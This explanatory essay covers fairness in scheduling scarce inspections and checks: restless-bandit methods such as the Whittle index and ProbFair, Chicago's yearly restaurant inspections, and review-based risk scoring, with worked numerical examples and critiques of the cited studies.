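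Without further checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, worth $3,750 in total. But it can spend $50 each to check whether the other eight pay their bills on time. Checking all eight costs $400 and identifies four good borrowers on average. The remaining $1,600 pays for loans to those four, worth $4,000. That is $250 more than without the checks, and every loan goes to the group that sorting would have excluded.

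Checking everyone would usually waste money. Cai and colleagues' algorithm concentrates on applicants near the margin, for whom new information could change the decision. For each possible cut-off, it uses a linear program to find the best applicants to check within the budget. The lender can also require a minimum benefit for each group.

Whether it is worth checking the mixed-up files in group B depends on the cost of each check. If the agency checks the flag on a B case scored 0.325, the score rises to 0.55 with probability 0.55 and otherwise falls to 0.05. If a check costs a fiftieth as much as a visit, the agency can check about 90 flagged files and make 49 visits to each group, all to cases scored 0.55. It finds about 54 positives, half of them in B. Sorting found 55, all in A, so the price of fairness is only about one positive. Once a check costs more than about 38% as much as a visit,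 the agency finds more positives by using the equal-opportunity order on the unchecked files.

The agency must know roughly what a check would reveal before it can decide whom to check. Cai and colleagues suggest learning this from a small random sample. Sometimes a visit is the only way to check, because a patient who has never had a test has no result to look up. Equal-opportunity ranking gives more visits to the group with less information on file, and Rastogi and Joachims point out that the results can be used to train a better model for the next round.

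## Inspections that recur: guaranteeing attention over time

When a health department reaches the end of its list of restaurants, it starts again. By then, some kitchens have got worse and others have improved because of the last visit. The department has new results only for the places it visited. Berger-Wolf, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process*, point out that earlier work treated scheduling as a static problem, with a fixed number of inspections in a fixed period. Over several years, a department also chooses how often to visit each place, so fairness depends on how long a place or a group can go without a visit.

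### Scores that nobody corrects

Suppose a department can visit two of three restaurants each round. The department scores each restaurant by the share of its past inspections that found a critical violation. One of the three, a café, has a good record but now has a new owner. An inspector would now find a violation there 70% of the time, compared with about 40% at the other two.

| | Diner | Grill | Café |
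|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 3 of 5 = 0.60 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 1 of 5 = 0.20 |
| After round 1 | clean, 0.50 | violation, 0.60 | no visit, 0.20 |
| After round 2 | violation, 0.57 | clean, 0.50 | no visit, 0.20 |
| After round 3 | clean, 0.50 | clean, 0.43 | no visit, 0.20 |

Each round improves the estimates for the diner and the grill, while the café's score stays badly out of date. Even if the grill had passed every time, its score would have taken six visits to fall to the café's.

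Insurers have the same problem when they investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), this can make learning inconsistent, meaning the estimates may never approach the truth, however many claims the insurer investigates. The paper proposes a randomised rule that still favours high predictions. In the restaurant example, the department could visit the top scorer each round and draw lots between the other two for the second visit. The café would then have a seven-in-eight chance of at least one visit in three rounds.

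*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proved that a model which learns from the crimes officers discover can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken the loop but can't remove it unless the data that goes into the model is also corrected. Restaurant inspections add a second difficulty, because a visit changes the kitchen as well as the record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the two difficulties in one formal model, in which decisions alter the population and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases it selects.

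### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Researchers call this kind of planning problem a restless bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each restaurant corresponds to a machine, and each visit to a pull of its arm. The department can visit only a few restaurants each round, and the problem is called "restless" because restaurants change even when nobody visits them.

Finding the best inspection plan for many places is usually far too slow. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut that, applied here, gives each place its own index and visits the places with the highest ones. A place's index is the visiting fee at which inspecting it now and leaving it for another round would be equally good.

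Tripathi and Modiano (2019), in *A Whittle Index Approach to Minimizing Functions of Age of Information*, derived a simple formula for costs that never fall between visits. They were scheduling wireless sensors, but it fits inspections too. If f(h) is the cost in the h-th month since the last visit, the index is

$$W(h) = h\,f(h+1) - \bigl[f(1)+f(2)+\dots+f(h)\bigr].$$

Suppose an inspector can visit either a bakery or a canteen each month. The risk to the bakery's customers is one unit in the first month after a visit, two in the second, and so on. The canteen serves five times as many people, so its risk is five times as high.

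| Months since the last visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's index | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Canteen's index | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |

The bakery's index in month three is 3 × 4 − (1 + 2 + 3) = 6. If each visit carried a fee of 6, visiting every three months would cost (1 + 2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4 units a month. Visiting every four months would cost the same, since (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6)/4 = 4.

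The department visits the canteen until the bakery's index passes 5, so the bakery gets every third visit. The total risk then averages 8.7 units a month. If the department sorted by current risk, the bakery wouldn't come first until its sixth month, and the average would be 9.3. Tripathi and Modiano proved that, with two cases and reliable visits, the index always gives the best possible schedule.

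The schedule that minimises total risk can still leave some places with no visits. Suppose the bakery's risk rises to two units and stays there. Its index never exceeds 1, so the canteen gets every visit. This keeps the total risk to its minimum of 7 units a month, compared with 8.3 if the bakery got every third visit. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, explain that the index favours cases where a visit makes the most difference, even if the same few get all the visits. In a simulation by Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, a health programme could help 10 of 100 patients in each of 100 rounds. Under the Whittle index, nearly half the patients never got help.

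### One visit a year in Chicago

Mao and Perrault adapted the method to Chicago, where they say the health department promises each food business exactly one inspection in a yearly window. In their model, a business is either passing or failing each month, and an inspection always restores it to passing. A neural network trained on the city's records estimates how quickly each business starts failing again.

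The ordinary index rule can't keep the city's promise, because it looks at one month at a time and several windows may close together. Mao and Perrault therefore plan the whole year with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Let a be 1 if the department visits business i in month t and 0 otherwise, and let w be the business's index in that month. The program solves

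$$\max_a \sum_i\sum_t a_{it}\,w_{it} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t a_{it}=1,\quad \sum_i a_{it}\le k,$$

where k is the monthly capacity and a must be 0 outside the window. With one visit per business, a computer can solve it quickly even for long lists. The method can also choose the two-month windows themselves, placing them so that owners can't work out in which month the inspector will come.

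Mao and Perrault report gains of up to 24% in simulation and 33% on real data from 1,801 Chicago businesses. Both figures come from a version that allows some businesses a second visit each year, with capacity for 10% to 15% of businesses a month instead of 9%, so part of the gain may come from extra inspections. The gains were smaller when each business got exactly one visit, and most of them depended on choosing the windows well. The real data supplied only the estimates of how quickly businesses fall out of compliance. Mao and Perrault did not test the schedules in actual kitchens, and they used the same estimates to build the schedules and to evaluate them.

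### What a yearly visit guarantees

If every business is inspected within the same two-month window each year, none goes much more than 14 months between inspections. Inspections that frequent would have been enough to correct the café's score. An outsider can easily check the guarantee, since it depends on dates rather than estimates of risk.

Guaranteeing each restaurant an inspection doesn't guarantee equal treatment of groups, which Mao and Perrault leave outside the scope of their study. Suppose groups A and B have 50 restaurants each, and the department can make 120 visits a year. Every restaurant gets one visit, and the 20 spare visits all go to different restaurants in group A. If hazards arise at random times and last until the next inspection, they last six months on average at a restaurant visited once a year and three months at one with two evenly spaced visits. The average is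 then 4.8 months in group A and 6 months in group B, even though every restaurant received its guaranteed visit.

The guarantee also treats all visits as equal. In Mao and Perrault's model, an inspection fixes the kitchen whether or not the inspector is strict. Since the model learns from recorded results, restaurants with lenient inspectors will look as though they rarely fall out of compliance, and the spare visits will tend to go to other restaurants.

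Publishing a response time doesn't ensure that there are enough inspectors to meet it. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, compared New York's published response times with its parks department's actual responses. The city promised to respond to reports of illegal tree damage within 8 days and hazardous trees within 14. Many requests took longer, some never got an inspection, and delays for the same kind of problem differed between boroughs. Inspectors usually reached hazardous trees sooner than illegal damage, despite the longer promised time. This was sensible, but it shows how little the published times guided the work.

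Liu and Garg then used the city's records to simulate other ways of dividing inspectors between boroughs. Some were faster overall and more equal than the existing arrangement, because a long delay in one borough also raises the city's average. Large gains in equality slowed inspections only slightly, except near the extremes. Liu and Garg warn against the common practice of basing promises on past performance, because it turns old decisions about whom to serve first into official policy.

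### A minimum chance or a deadline

Not every agency can promise everyone a yearly visit. Herlihy and colleagues instead guarantee each case a minimum chance of selection in every round. Their method, ProbFair, gives case i a fixed chance p and chooses the chances to solve

$$\max_p \sum_i f_i(p_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell \le p_i \le u,\quad \sum_i p_i \le k.$$

Here f is the long-run share of time the case would spend in a good state, and ℓ is the guaranteed minimum. A lottery then picks exactly k cases each round with those chances.

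They tested it on 100 simulated patients, 20 of whom could get help in each of 180 rounds. Benefit in the table is the extra time patients spent in good health, as a percentage of the extra time achieved with the Whittle index.

| Rule | Minimum expected turns per patient | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | no minimum | 100% |
| At least a 1 in 18 chance each round | 10 | 89% |
| At least one turn every 18 rounds | 10 | 91% |
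| At least a 1 in 10 chance each round | 18 | 81% |
| At least one turn every 10 rounds | 18 | 82% |
| Everyone in strict rotation | 36 | 57% |

In the best of the three versions tested, the rules with deadlines did slightly better than ProbFair. Herlihy and colleagues prefer ProbFair because they can prove that it comes close to the best result possible under its own constraints, and the deadline rules have no such proof. But a patient with a 1 in 18 chance each round has a 36% chance of getting no help for 18 rounds in a row. For inspections, a deadline seems clearly better, and Tripathi and Modiano add a theoretical reason. If the penalty for waiting triples every round, any lottery with fixed chances has an unlimited average penalty, even for two identical cases, while taking turns keeps it bounded.

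The chances ProbFair assigns also ignore a case's current condition, so a restaurant with a burst sewage pipe would have the same chance of inspection as the week before. In the simulation, ProbFair with no minimum still achieved 97% of the benefit of the Whittle index, which does take current conditions into account.

Li and Varakantham's softer rule, SoftFair, requires only that a case never has a better chance than another case that would benefit more in the long run. They draw cases by lottery, with weights of

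$$e^{c\lambda_i},$$

where λ is the long-run benefit of helping case i now. This is the same kind of lottery as the Plackett-Luce model. On data about patients with sleep apnoea, who often stop using their breathing machines, SoftFair achieved 93% of the benefit of an unconstrained policy. Choosing patients at random achieved 79%, so there wasn't much to lose on this task.

The fairness rule sets no minimum level of attention, and the agency chooses c. As c grows, SoftFair approaches the policy that ignored nearly half of the patients, while still satisfying the rule. The rule protects people with strong claims from losing out to people with weaker ones, but it does little for anyone at the back of the queue.

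### Attention in proportion to benefit

Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, criticise both approaches. A universal minimum ignores differences between cases, and the softer rule can leave some with hardly any attention. They carry the idea of exposure in proportion to merit from a single ranking to repeated decisions. Merit here is the long-run benefit of attention, which they define as

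$$\mu_i = f_i(1) - f_i(0),$$

the share of time the case is in a good state if it always gets a visit, minus the share if it never does. This avoids spending visits on a kitchen that would stay clean anyway.

For example, suppose constant visits would keep one restaurant safe 89% of the time instead of 25%, and another 90% of the time instead of 80%. Their merits are 0.64 and 0.10. Sood and colleagues make the chance of a visit proportional to e to the power cμ and mostly use c = 3, which gives the first restaurant 83% of the visits. With c = 1 it would get 63%. The theory doesn't determine which split is fair. Saito and Joachims raised a similar objection to proportional exposure in a single ranking.

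The method learns from experience how cases behave, so it doesn't need to know this in advance. Sood and colleagues prove that over T episodes its total departure from the fair shares grows no faster than the square root of T ln T, so the average departure shrinks towards zero. The proof applies only when there is one visit per round. With more visits, exact proportionality could require visiting an outstanding case with a probability above 1.

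This method would be hard to apply to inspections, because it assumes the agency can see the condition of every case in every round, including the ones it doesn't visit. The proof also allows for an initial learning period, which took 8 to 36 episodes of 200 rounds in the tests. At one round a day, that would be roughly 4 to 20 years.

These rules protect individuals, but a whole district can still fall behind. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (Tang, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that asks volunteers to carry surplus food to people who need it. Under an earlier algorithm for choosing whom to notify, volunteers completed almost 90% of trips in some areas, such as downtown, but only 40% in some outer suburbs. Tang and colleagues let the number of notifications vary by region, so places with few volunteers can get more.

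However, their program sets those numbers to maximise total success. In the extreme case they use to show why budgets should vary, the better policy spends nothing in one of two situations. A city that wants every district served would have to add a minimum for each.

*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) uses a modified Whittle index for jobs with deadlines, aiming for fair results rather than fair selection. Herlihy and colleagues had decided against requiring equal results for patients, because an agency controls who gets help but only partly controls what happens next, and because requiring them could greatly reduce total benefit.

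### Re-ranking as reviews arrive

Most inspection models recalculate their scores on a fixed cycle, so a kitchen that deteriorates the month after a clean inspection goes unnoticed. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, propose updating the queue whenever a worrying customer review appears. They tested the idea on records from Santa Clara County, California. With S as the last inspection score out of 100 and t as the days since then, a restaurant's risk is

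$$(100-S)\,e^{-0.01t} + B(t).$$

B adds points for reviews that a language model classifies as describing a safety risk, if they were posted since the last inspection. Older reviews don't count, because an inspector has checked the kitchen since then.

Oddly, the first term falls as the last inspection gets older. A restaurant that scored a poor 72 a year ago now has 0.7 points, while one that scored 98 last week has 1.9. Old evidence does deserve less weight, but in this formula a lack of recent evidence counts as safety. Used alone, the first term would recreate the café's problem, whereas the Whittle index for a kitchen never falls as the months pass.

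Bhat and colleagues first tested this term without reviews on 7,953 inspections. Under the resulting schedule, major violations were found after 261 days on average, compared with 330 days when inspectors went first to the places that had gone longest without an inspection. This 69-day gain is the study's main result, but the two schedules included very different numbers of visits.

| Schedule | Restaurants visited | Major violations caught | Average days to detection |
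|---|---|---|---|
| Longest since last visit | 100% | 89.7% | 329.7 |
| Last score below 90 | 36% | 65.0% | 312.3 |
| Decaying score | 30% | 49.0% | 260.7 |

The averages count only the violations that each schedule caught. If a department finds ten violations, one a month, the average is 5.5 months. If it stops after the fifth, the average falls to 3 months, though half of the violations remain undetected. The decaying score is informative, since visiting a random 30% of restaurants would catch only about 30% of violations. But a fair test of speed would give both schedules the same number of visits.

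The test of reviews used eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. Inspection history alone flagged none of them in advance. With reviews, the system flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure. It also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that stayed open, though one of those may have had a real problem and fixed it.

Eight closures can show that the idea is possible but can't establish how often it works, especially because Bhat and colleagues tuned the review settings on the same eight cases. At least one success is also doubtful. The review that flagged a Red Robin 126 days before its vermin closure described undercooked chicken and a customer's illness. Those complaints would have justified a visit but may have had nothing to do with the vermin.

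### Who writes the reviews

The system missed one of the eight restaurants because the researchers had no reviews of it from the months between its last inspection and its closure. Some restaurants will always have few reviews, whatever the state of their kitchens.

To protect owners from a single anonymous complaint, Bhat and colleagues usually give a lone warning only 30% of its normal weight, with exceptions for severe reports and restaurants with poor records. Two or more warnings count in full. Suppose 2% of reviews of a restaurant with a dirty kitchen mention the dirt. If the restaurant gets 200 reviews a year, it has a 91% chance of at least two warnings in that year. If it gets five, the chance is 0.4%. The safeguard is reasonable for owners, but it leaves customers of restaurants with few reviews almost unprotected.

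Reviewers may also judge restaurants unequally. Berger-Wolf and colleagues warn that complaints reflect both customers' prejudices and differences in who reports problems. Kannan and colleagues note that Chicago excluded complaint inspections from its training data to avoid such bias. Using reviews could reintroduce that bias and lead inspectors to visit restaurants serving some cuisines too often.

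Too many visits can hurt customers as well as owners. Berger-Wolf and colleagues note that people on low incomes suffer more from foodborne illness and often live where there are few places to buy food. People fall ill if inspectors neglect those shops, but some shops may close if inspected too heavily, leaving residents with even less choice.

A county could limit the damage by paying for review-driven visits from a separate budget, so that they never displace a guaranteed inspection, and by publishing who gets them. Bhat and colleagues want to test their system by acting on some of its warnings, withholding others and comparing what inspectors find. That would show whether the warnings are accurate, but it would provide no information about kitchens that nobody reviews. To learn about those, the county would also have to inspect a random sample of restaurants with no warnings.
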